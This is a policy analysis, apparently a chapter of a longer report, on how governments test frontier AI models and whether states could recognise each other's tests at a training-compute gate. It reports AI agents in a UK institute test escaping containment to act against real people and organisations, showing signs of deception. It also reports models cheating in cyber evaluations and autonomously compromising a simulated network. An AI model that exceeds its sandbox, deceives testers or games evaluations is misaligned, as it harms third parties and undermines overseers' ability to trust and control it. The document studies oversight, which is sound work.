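The UK AI Security Institute has the longest public record of testing. By its own account, it had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024, six months after its founding, and studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. But it is a research organisation inside a government department, and Britain has no law on frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, examines the consequences. Developers cooperate with the institute voluntarily, so it has no guarantee of seeing a model before release or of hearing about incidents. If its assessment differs from the company's, the company has no obligation to act. The report lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any legal right to access models or power to stop their deployment. In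 October, the institute had said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI has voluntary agreements to test major developers' models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release. In its October post, the UK institute named a partner called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be CAISI under a new name.

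The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of the four with its own legal power to access a company's models. China has no single institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, links universities and state-backed laboratories and represents the country at meetings of safety institutes, but the Cyberspace Administration of China has the power to stop a product. Under rules from 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion.

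| Body | Staff | Budget | Can it demand access? | Can it block a model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | About £66 million a year in 2025 | No | No |
| CAISI (US) | Probably a few dozen in 2025 | Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 in 2025, for all its work on AI | About €46.5 million at its founding | Yes, since August 2026 | The Commission can, but only in the EU market |
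| China's association | Members' own staff | No separate public budget | No, but the Cyberspace Administration can | No, but the Cyberspace Administration can |

The bodies have probably grown since, but the best-funded of them spent less in a year than a leading developer spends on a single large training run. None has powers designed for a compute gate. A gate would have to control training, and even the European and Chinese rules mainly concern products offered to the public.

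China's registration tests also measure something different, because the standard behind them is largely about what a chatbot says, including whether it contradicts the state's political values. A model could answer all such questions acceptably and still be able to break into a network. Chinese officials are increasingly paying attention to other dangers. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), guidance from the national committee on cybersecurity standards, warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development might escape human foresight and control.

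### The American system and its secret threshold

President Donald Trump created the current American system on June 2, 2026, with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works in three steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified tests of how well models can attack computer systems. They consult other agencies, including NIST.
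2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and which models qualify.
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

Companies can decline to take part, and the order rules out using this system to create a compulsory licence. The NSA must build its tests whether or not companies participate, which is why Breaking Defense (2026) reported that nobody could opt out of the agency's oversight. In August, an official said the White House had completed the framework on time and was discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

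The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment. The order doesn't address most of the questions a compute gate raises. Its tests cover hacking but not biological weapons or AI that automates AI research, and the review comes after training. It also gives an intelligence agency the lead role, while the institute that already had testing agreements with the companies is consulted only through its parent body.

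The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, identifies three ways dangerous models could go undetected. Major developers might refuse to take part, the NSA might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money. A government that collects sensitive details about every leading model becomes an attractive target for spies, as would the international headquarters in MIRI's draft treaty.

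The NSA has good reasons to keep its test questions secret from developers as well as attackers. But it also keeps the threshold secret, so an outsider cannot tell whether it applied the same standard to two rival companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and judges models by it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes.

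The federation wants the Pentagon to appoint assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. These assessors would probably catch technical errors, and using them avoids the problem of Gujarat's auditors. They would do less to reassure a foreign government, because the Pentagon funds the centres and also buys the models.

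In practice, the American government has gone further than the order. By July it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a bill to license the release of advanced models as in effect formalising the administration's existing approach. So a government can act against one of its own leading companies. But unless it publishes the rule it is applying, a developer cannot plan a training run around its decisions and a rival state cannot check them.

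Congress may replace this arrangement. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were negotiating a draft bill in September that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. The White House is also relying on private evaluators. Leading developers have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the government will have recreated the arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat.

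### Europe's legal powers

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving a public body what a certifier needs. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will, so officials may hear of a training run before it ends.

Officials can then demand documents. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if the documents do not establish whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation with a formal alert. The AI Office may appoint outside experts to do the testing, and the Commission can demand access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including the source code. That could cover most of the levels of access in the previous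 section, though developers and officials have not yet settled how much an evaluator may see in practice.

If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. A gate would need this kind of appeal, which the American order lacks.

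The Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2, 2026. It does not appear to have announced a compulsory evaluation by early December, although it could be investigating without saying so. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and officials usually begin by asking for information. Nobody has yet seen whether the AI Office can draw out a frontier model's full abilities against its developer's wishes, or whether the Commission would withdraw a product that millions of Europeans use.

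The law also has a gap, because it generally applies once a developer puts a model on the EU market and exempts research and development before that. An American company that trained a model above the agreed limit and used it only internally, in California, might never give the Commission grounds to act.

### Testing GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy

The best recent evidence of a government's technical ability comes from Britain. On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published the results of its hardest cyber test in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising attacks. The range, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research.

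Zero Energy, unlike many cyber ranges, has no weakness planted for the attacker to find. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that the institute designed it with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and that experts spent five months building it following good security practice. A model therefore had to find real flaws and combine them into an attack without human help.

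OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). In a blog post on the results, the institute put the median cost at $168.

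Twelve attempts are a small sample, but twelve successes are strong evidence that the model succeeds more than three times in four under the same conditions. If p is the model's true chance of success in a run, the chance of twelve successes in a row is p¹², which falls below 5% when p is less than about 0.78.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could do. No security team was watching the network, and the institute's setup error gave the models more initial access than intended.

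If a developer were refused certification at a compute gate on this evidence, it would appeal, reasonably, by citing the setup error. The certifier could then correct the error and repeat the test. Twelve more runs at the median price would cost about $2,000, so the certifier would have no good reason to leave the question unresolved.

Designing the test takes the most work. The AI Security Institute had expected the Zero Energy range to challenge models for some time, but they beat it on the first attempt. The institute reported that an earlier, easier range, The Last Ones, was first completed only in April, when Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A range that every new model beats can still show that a model is dangerous, but it can't show how much more dangerous one model is than another, and a gate depends on that comparison. If a range takes five months to build and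 new models arrive faster than that, an institute needs several teams building ranges at once.

The UK AI Security Institute's other work suggests that it understands how tests can mislead. In 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, and that letting models use more compute during a test changed how capable they appeared. A less experienced tester might have counted the cheating as skill, or underestimated a model because it had too little compute.

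The Zero Energy result is weaker evidence about the institute's independence. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's own decision to give both models its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical". Because they agreed, the test did not show what the institute could have done if OpenAI had rated the models as safe.

### An escape from a government test

Four months earlier, the same institute had lost control of a test. On July 28, its staff noticed unusual data transfers out of their systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that they found AI agents working on a cybersecurity challenge had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

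The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with some safety filters disabled. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that the institute had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agents' behaviour was more severe than the institute had anticipated and showed signs of deception. So a government laboratory made much the same containment mistake as the companies had that summer.

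The institute handled the aftermath well. It stopped the tests, published a technical report on its failings within about a week, and by October had described its security changes and its investigation of why Mythos 5 had attacked a software supplier. It could be this open because it is a civilian research body. An intelligence agency running classified tests would find it harder to admit a similar accident, and foreign governments would have to wonder how many it had concealed.

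### What a government stands to gain

A government laboratory doesn't lose sales when it fails a model, but its government may want the country's AI companies to succeed. The White House promises in Executive Order 14409 to enhance America's "global AI dominance". TC260 calls promoting AI innovation China's first priority, alongside preventing serious risks. European governments have protected their own companies too. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules on the most general AI models with codes of conduct, which suited the French developer Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha.

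A government's interest in its own companies can affect how officials present a test even when the testers work honestly. CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 and found them less capable and less secure than American ones. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The measurements may well have been right, but a Chinese official would still hesitate to let the same department decide whether an American company qualified for a larger training run.

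Military use creates a more direct conflict of interest. The Congressional Research Service reports that three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence. That work should help it recognize a dangerous hacking model, but it also gives the agency a reason to want one. Its tests are therefore second-party assessments, made by a prospective user.

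The same interest could lead a government to treat a company too harshly. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the armed forces use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The US government later made Anthropic suspend access to a model. The reason may have been entirely technical, but outsiders can't rule out other motives without seeing the evidence.

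Politicians can also redirect an institute. Trump revoked the previous president's main AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his administration removed the word "safety" from the American institute's name that June. Britain had made a similar change in February. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a White House campaign, begun in 2026, to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". It recounts that the homeland security secretary paused to correct a reporter's wording during a nationwide halt of air traffic in November. The name itself matters little, but an institute that has to change its vocabulary because a president wants it to may find it hard to refuse a company the president admires. CAISI and the UK institute have little of the legal protection that central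 banks and courts have against this kind of pressure.

Staff move between national institutes and AI developers in both directions. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Without such people the institutes could not have built tests like Zero Energy, so banning these moves would do more harm than good. A gate could instead keep staff out of decisions about their recent employers. The waiting period that Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors could also apply to the people who sign the gate's certifications.

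Britain has in some ways less of a conflict of interest than the United States or China because most of the leading developers are foreign, but that also gives it less power over them. The institute has partnerships with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and others, and those companies could restrict its access if it caused them trouble, as they could with METR. The Commons committee also hopes that Britain will earn money by exporting AI testing services, which gives the country some interest in staying on good terms with the companies that would buy them.

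### What only a government can bring

Despite these conflicts, a private evaluator cannot replace the state, because it has no power to enter a data centre, compel testimony or stop a training run. A developer can lose its business for defying a court order, whereas losing a dispute with METR brings it bad publicity.

Governments also know things that private testers are not allowed to know. A tester needs classified information about warhead design to judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear warhead is correct. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of biological weapons and of the methods that foreign intelligence services use to break into networks. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) relies partly on this argument to call for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It says that these models' risks may be new and that government expertise and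 sensitive data are especially valuable. Microsoft sells AI and has invested heavily in OpenAI, so the rule would bind its own business, though a large company can also bear the cost of regulation more easily than a small one.

A government can act on what it learns. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the Zero Energy test, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. An outside evaluator can publish a warning, but hospitals and power companies have no duty to read it.

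A test can estimate the chance that a model causes a catastrophe, but someone must still decide whether to accept that risk on everyone's behalf. The Commons committee concludes that this decision must rest with a government accountable to Parliament, and it is hard to see a better answer within one country. The argument is weaker if the evidence is secret, because voters cannot hold a minister responsible for a classified threshold, and only a few legislators with security clearance could try. It also doesn't cover people in other countries, since a British or Chinese citizen has no vote on an American approval, whatever risk it brings them.

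These points support having a government sign the certification more than having it do the testing. A state could use its legal power to get access for outside testers, do only the classified testing itself, and answer publicly for the decision.

### Examiners who stay inside the company

Some American proposals would station officials permanently inside the companies, where they could see models during development. One is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short, unsigned policy document from November whose authorship has not been established.

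Its first element is a public hazard scale for AI, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale within six months. Higher levels would require stronger safeguards. A team of federal examiners in each leading company would then have full access to its facilities and models to check whether the safeguards matched the hazard. The examiners would deal only with national security, not business decisions or content moderation. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face penalties. The proposal doesn't specify whether an examiner could stop a training run.

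The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from December, is more explicit. Hashim and colleagues report that it would have government evaluators inside the companies test models before both internal and external deployment, and would let the commerce secretary block a release. CAISI could also set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model, which would let it run something very like a compute gate. Two rival bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would leave the testing to independent organisations. The SAFE draft has Democratic sponsors and a Republican one, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and developers could produce several generations of models in that time.

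The model for resident examiners comes from nuclear power and banking. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two inspectors at each working plant. They can go almost anywhere without an escort, and the commission moves them within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the operator. Plant owners pay for inspection through fees to the commission but have no say in who inspects them. The inspectors report what they observe to the commission, which decides whether to order a shutdown.

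In 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and prepared to order a shutdown by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the commission let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Resident inspectors had been at the plant throughout. The commission's inspector general later found that concern about the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced the decision to allow the delay. An AI developer waiting for approval of a training run worth billions of dollars would also object that it was losing money.

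Bank supervision has had similar failures. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades made in London, although its main federal supervisor had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had withheld information, but also that the supervisor had not followed up reports it received of broken risk limits. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to study its supervision, and he found that its staff deferred too much to the banks. People who work alongside a company's staff every day depend on their goodwill for information, and come to see problems as they do.

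Resident examiners would still save time at a compute gate, because they would already know how the developer trains its models and would not need to spend the first weeks of each application asking for documents. They could also notice when a company is preparing an undeclared run. To limit the loss of independence, the agency could rotate them between companies and have a separate off-site team review their findings before anyone signs off.

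Finding enough of them would be harder. Teams of ten at six developers would require 60 specialists, more than half the number of technical staff at the UK institute in 2025, and a second team to review their work would require more. Recruitment would be more difficult than for bank examiners, because thousands of people understand banking, while most of the people who could recognise a dangerous training method as it develops are the ones developing it.

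## Will one state accept another state's tests?

If American examiners approved an American model for a larger training run, China would have to decide whether to rely on their approval. It could insist on repeating every test, which would roughly double the specialist work and require American developers to admit Chinese testers. Or it could accept the American results and expect the United States to accept Chinese results in return, an arrangement trade negotiators call mutual recognition.

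A state can accept another state's test results and still make its own decision. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted each other's laboratory data on chemical safety if the laboratories follow agreed methods and submit to government inspection. Each country still decides for itself whether to allow a chemical. At a compute gate, China might accept an American figure for how often a model breaks into a test network but reject the US government's conclusion that the risk is low enough for a larger run.

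### When recognition is reasonable

A state can reasonably rely on foreign tests under three conditions. First, the foreign testers must be about as competent as its own. Second, both countries must use the same test standard, including details such as how much compute a model may use on a task. The UK AI Security Institute found that changing that limit changes how capable a model appears. Third, the foreign testers and their government must not stand to gain from lenient testing.

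Governments can make their examiners more competent and agree on standards with enough work, but removing the gain from leniency is much harder. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer both want to go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If American examiners overlook a problem and the American developer starts three months early, the United States gets the lead, while both countries bear the added risk of a catastrophe. If they find a reason to delay the Chinese developer, the United States gains again. Chinese examiners have the same temptations in reverse.

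A government that weighed only its own country's interests would approve a run when

benefit to itself > probability of catastrophe × harm to itself.

Suppose a government counts only the harm within its own borders. If half the harm would fall abroad, the government would accept up to twice the risk it would accept if it counted all the harm.

After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that keeping American laboratories in the lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A Chinese official who heard this would expect American examiners to feel some pressure to pass American models.

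A state also has reasons to be strict with its own companies. A dangerous model might well harm that state's citizens first, and if a false pass were discovered, other states could stop accepting its tests for all its developers. That threat works well in trade, where a country sends thousands of products through the system each year, but it would work less well if one early approval could give a developer a lasting lead.

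Trade also differs from a compute gate because an importing country can keep out a product if it distrusts the foreign certificate. It cannot keep out the effects of a training run on another continent, so its refusal to accept the certificate would matter only if a treaty made that refusal binding.

### Security certificates for computer products

Governments have recognised each other's certificates for firewalls, operating systems and smartcards since the late 1990s under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. A manufacturer writes down what its product should protect and against which attacks, then pays a private laboratory to examine the design and test the product. The laboratory needs a licence from the national certification body, which monitors the evaluation, reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate.

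The other members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept that certificate without repeating the work. More than 30 countries belong to the arrangement, though many accept certificates without issuing them. Before a country may issue certificates, experts from other members watch its certifiers handle real evaluations, and they return about every five years. These visits mainly check competence and do less to prevent leniency, because the manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory and may also choose which country to apply in.

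The Common Criteria have seven evaluation assurance levels. At EAL1, the evaluator mainly checks that the product works as its documents describe. At EAL4, the evaluator also studies the detailed design and some of the source code. At EAL7, the manufacturer must supply mathematical proofs about the design. Members recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4 until September 2014, when they lowered the general limit to EAL2. They kept the EAL4 limit for products that a laboratory had tested against a detailed standard that experts from several members had written together for that type of product.

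The members said they wanted to make evaluations more comparable, reproducible and affordable, so the lower limit does not by itself show distrust. At higher levels, more depends on the evaluator's judgement, and two competent laboratories may judge the same design differently. The members were willing to rely on a foreign laboratory only where a joint standard left little to its judgement. Sign-off at a compute gate would require much more judgement, because it is partly a forecast.

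A smaller group of European countries, all close allies, went further. They recognised certificates up to EAL7, the highest level, for smartcards and a few similar devices that their laboratories had examined for years. The certificates had to come from members that had shown special competence with those devices.

Even these evaluations could miss serious flaws. In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues found that widely used security chips from the German company Infineon generated weak encryption keys. The faulty software had passed an evaluation at EAL5 or above. Estonia, which used the chips in its national identity cards, had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 cards.

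China has adopted the Common Criteria as a national standard but does not belong to the recognition arrangement. So it shares a test standard with the United States in this field, but neither country automatically accepts the other's certificates.

### Aircraft certificates and the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators rely on each other's work even though one airliner crash can kill hundreds of people. A new airliner needs a type certificate from the regulator in the country responsible for its design. Regulators elsewhere then validate the certificate, usually by examining new features and the points where their rules differ, and accepting the rest. The United States has agreements on validation with the European Union and China.

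How closely a regulator checks an aircraft that another regulator has certified depends on how much it trusts that regulator. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, within weeks of the FAA. The Chinese C919, a competitor to the 737, received its certificate from the Civil Aviation Administration of China in September 2022. In 2025, EASA's director said that European approval of the C919 would take another three to six years.

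The quick approval of the 737 MAX was a mistake. EASA had relied largely on the FAA, which had delegated much of the work to Boeing, so one wrong safety judgement spread to most of the countries that flew the aircraft. Recognition saves work by removing a second full examination, which in this case might have found the fault.

After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, on March 10, 2019, foreign regulators stopped following the FAA. China grounded the plane the next day. EASA suspended flights on March 12, and that evening the FAA's acting head said he still saw no basis for grounding it. The FAA grounded the plane on March 13, citing new evidence from the crash site and satellite data.

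The regulators also differed over when the aircraft could return to service. The FAA cleared it in November 2020. EASA reviewed the flight controls itself, ran its own test flights and cleared the aircraft in January 2021. It let pilots silence a false stall warning that could distract them, and it restricted some high-precision landings. China set conditions on the design, pilot training and the accident investigations. Its regulator published its requirements in December 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023.

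The groundings were right, and they show the value of letting each state withdraw its recognition quickly. Outsiders could not tell how much China's long delay was due to safety and how much to trade. The Chinese regulator had safety reasons, but China was also in a trade dispute with the United States, and Boeing was one of America's largest exporters. A developer refused by a rival state at a compute gate would be just as unsure of the state's motives, unless the agreement required the state to give its technical reasons and let others repeat the test.

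### What AI institutes have tested together

The closest AI has come to mutual recognition was in late 2024, when the American and British institutes separately tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and shared their findings. On an American set of 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best comparison model solved 35%. On the easier ("apprentice") tasks in a British set of 47 challenges, most of them private, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model solved 46%.

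Both results could be correct, since the institutes used different tasks and perhaps different comparison models. But a gate rule that blocked any model with greater hacking ability than existing ones would have blocked o1 based on the American results and allowed it based on the British results. The two countries are close allies and had no reason to mislead each other, so the conflict came from the lack of a shared standard.

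An international network of AI institutes has tried to develop a common method for testing AI models. It began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In a first exercise that month, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results.

The second exercise covered safety in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests, and the members compared human judgements of the answers with those of an AI model used as a judge. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) recommends running tests several times and checking how much the verdict depends on the choice of judge and on the wording and language of its instructions.

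In the third exercise, in 2025, the members tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, led by Singapore, and tests on hacking, led by Britain. Singapore's tests had 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, in English and eight other languages. Two models acted as agents with simulated tools, so harmful actions had no effect outside the test. Two other models judged the agents' actions, and then people did too.

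Honest testers can easily disagree under these scoring rules. If a user asked for something harmful, the agent passed by refusing. If the request was harmless but vague or risky, refusing counted as a failure, and the agent was supposed to ask for clarification or do the task safely. So if one tester considers a request malicious and another considers it careless, they will give the same refusal opposite marks. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting the intent behind a task can be subjective. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) returned to data leaks in a joint study with South Korea, and noted that human and automated scores may differ because opinions differ about a task and its context.

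The members measured these disagreements with a discrepancy rate:

discrepancy rate = tasks on which the person and the AI judge disagree ÷ tasks that the person could assess.

This rate could understate the real disagreement. The people could see the AI judges' verdicts as they worked, which may have drawn them towards the same answer. The rate is also based only on pass or fail. If a person thinks an agent began a fraud and the AI judge thinks the agent completed it, that doesn't count as disagreement, though a gate might treat the two findings very differently.

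Mutual recognition depends more on whether separate laboratories reach the same result. The exercises offer less evidence of this than the number of participants suggests. In Singapore's strand, one institute ran the main tests, while France and South Korea tried variations. The hacking strand was a better trial because three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

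*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who did what in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya first marked answers and later wrote tasks about fraud and phishing, but the paper found no record that it had run a model. A state in Kenya's position would have a say in the content of a test but might be unable to repeat it, so recognising another state's certificate could mean trusting a result it could not check.

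The United States helped lead the first exercise but does not appear among the participants in the second or third. No company's next training run depended on the results, so the exercises could show differences in testing methods but not whether a government would be lenient towards its own developers.

### The dispute over who tests first

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said that the government made the request "[b]ecause they're American companies" and wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

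Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute and had said that only certain American organisations could use it. METR tested the model, but a British government laboratory could not. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request applied to these models too, though neither company had confirmed that it would comply.

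On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the request, so developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) also reported the reversal but had no confirmation from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. The UK institute's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra fit the reported reversal, because the institute could not have switched off the model's safeguards without OpenAI's cooperation.

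The American security argument had some merit. Whoever first has a model that can find unknown flaws in software can use it to repair their own systems or attack someone else's. But every government could make the same argument, and they cannot all test first. An agreement on compute gates would therefore have to set the order of testing or give all the testers access on the same day. It could also require testers to report any flaws the model finds to those who can repair them.

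The episode is discouraging for wider recognition. Britain and the United States share some of their most secret intelligence, and their institutes had tested models together two years earlier. Yet one request from the American government interrupted access, which Britain had no legal right to demand. The American government also has a stronger tool in export controls, which it used earlier in 2026 to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. If the same controls applied at a gate, an American company that let a Chinese inspector test its model might be breaking the law, so an agreement would need an exemption for inspectors.

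### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China now discuss AI safety regularly, but they have not agreed to recognise or jointly run any tests. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes two conditions that China's state broadcaster published before talks in September. The two sides had to separate genuine security threats from commercial competition, and the United States had to prove that its rules were equally effective against its own companies. The broadcaster suggested that Washington first investigate companies such as Anthropic, disclose the purposes and rules of their "identification mechanisms" and subject them to third-party audits.

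The think tank considers the demand about American companies mostly met, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require independent audits from January 2028. That is generous, because Washington can hardly prove that its rules bind American companies while the National Security Agency's threshold is secret.

China has also suggested "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. The think tank wants a working group to find out what China means, and it wants the United States to consult its allies before considering any joint mechanism.

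So far the talks have made more progress on emergencies than on testing. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met on September 20, agreed to continue talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump and Xi approved a safety channel later that month, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

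Testing came up in November as part of a new dialogue in which the US and China would share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent says they would share best practices for testing advanced models before release. According to the same article, Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he feared losing America's lead.

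At the summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent said one of the trip's main achievements was an agreement that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's account of his remarks mentions no agreement on testing. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

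An alert channel is easier to agree on than shared certification, because a government can report an accident without revealing how it tests models. Similarly, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) suggests that the United States and China begin with standards for processes, such as incident response plans, and assigns safety thresholds and product testing to a group of like-minded countries with more similar attitudes to risk. This would be a sensible way to build trust, but it postpones the standards that a gate between the two rivals would need most.

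### Tests that rivals could share

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished, argues that there is growing agreement that developers should test models for four dangers before release: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. Some of these tests would be secret, while scientists could standardise others for open use.

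What two rivals could share depends on whether the test itself contains dangerous knowledge. A test of whether a model disobeys an order to shut down teaches an attacker almost nothing. A set of correct answers to questions about making a virus more infectious could be as dangerous as a model that knew them. One reasonable division would be:

| Danger | What both states could share | What each would keep |
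| --- | --- | --- |
| Deception and loss of control | Complete tests, scoring rules and results | A few fresh tasks, so that developers cannot train on them |
| Hacking | Simulated networks with flaws that are already public and repaired | Unknown flaws and the methods of intelligence services |
| Automated AI research | Tasks, time limits and the scores of human experts | Unpublished training methods |
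| Biological and chemical weapons | Rules for running tests, and harmless tasks that need similar skills | Dangerous questions and their answers |
| Nuclear weapons | Confirmation that a test took place, and a pass or fail | Everything else |

Tests for loss of control are the best place to start, because neither government wants a model to escape its developer, and tests for deception reveal few military secrets. The work would still carry some risk, since some of the elicitation techniques that help testers find hidden abilities also help developers get more out of their own models. For biological and nuclear weapons, each state would have to either trust a secret test it had not seen or run its own test inside secure hardware of the kind Google tried in its pilot.

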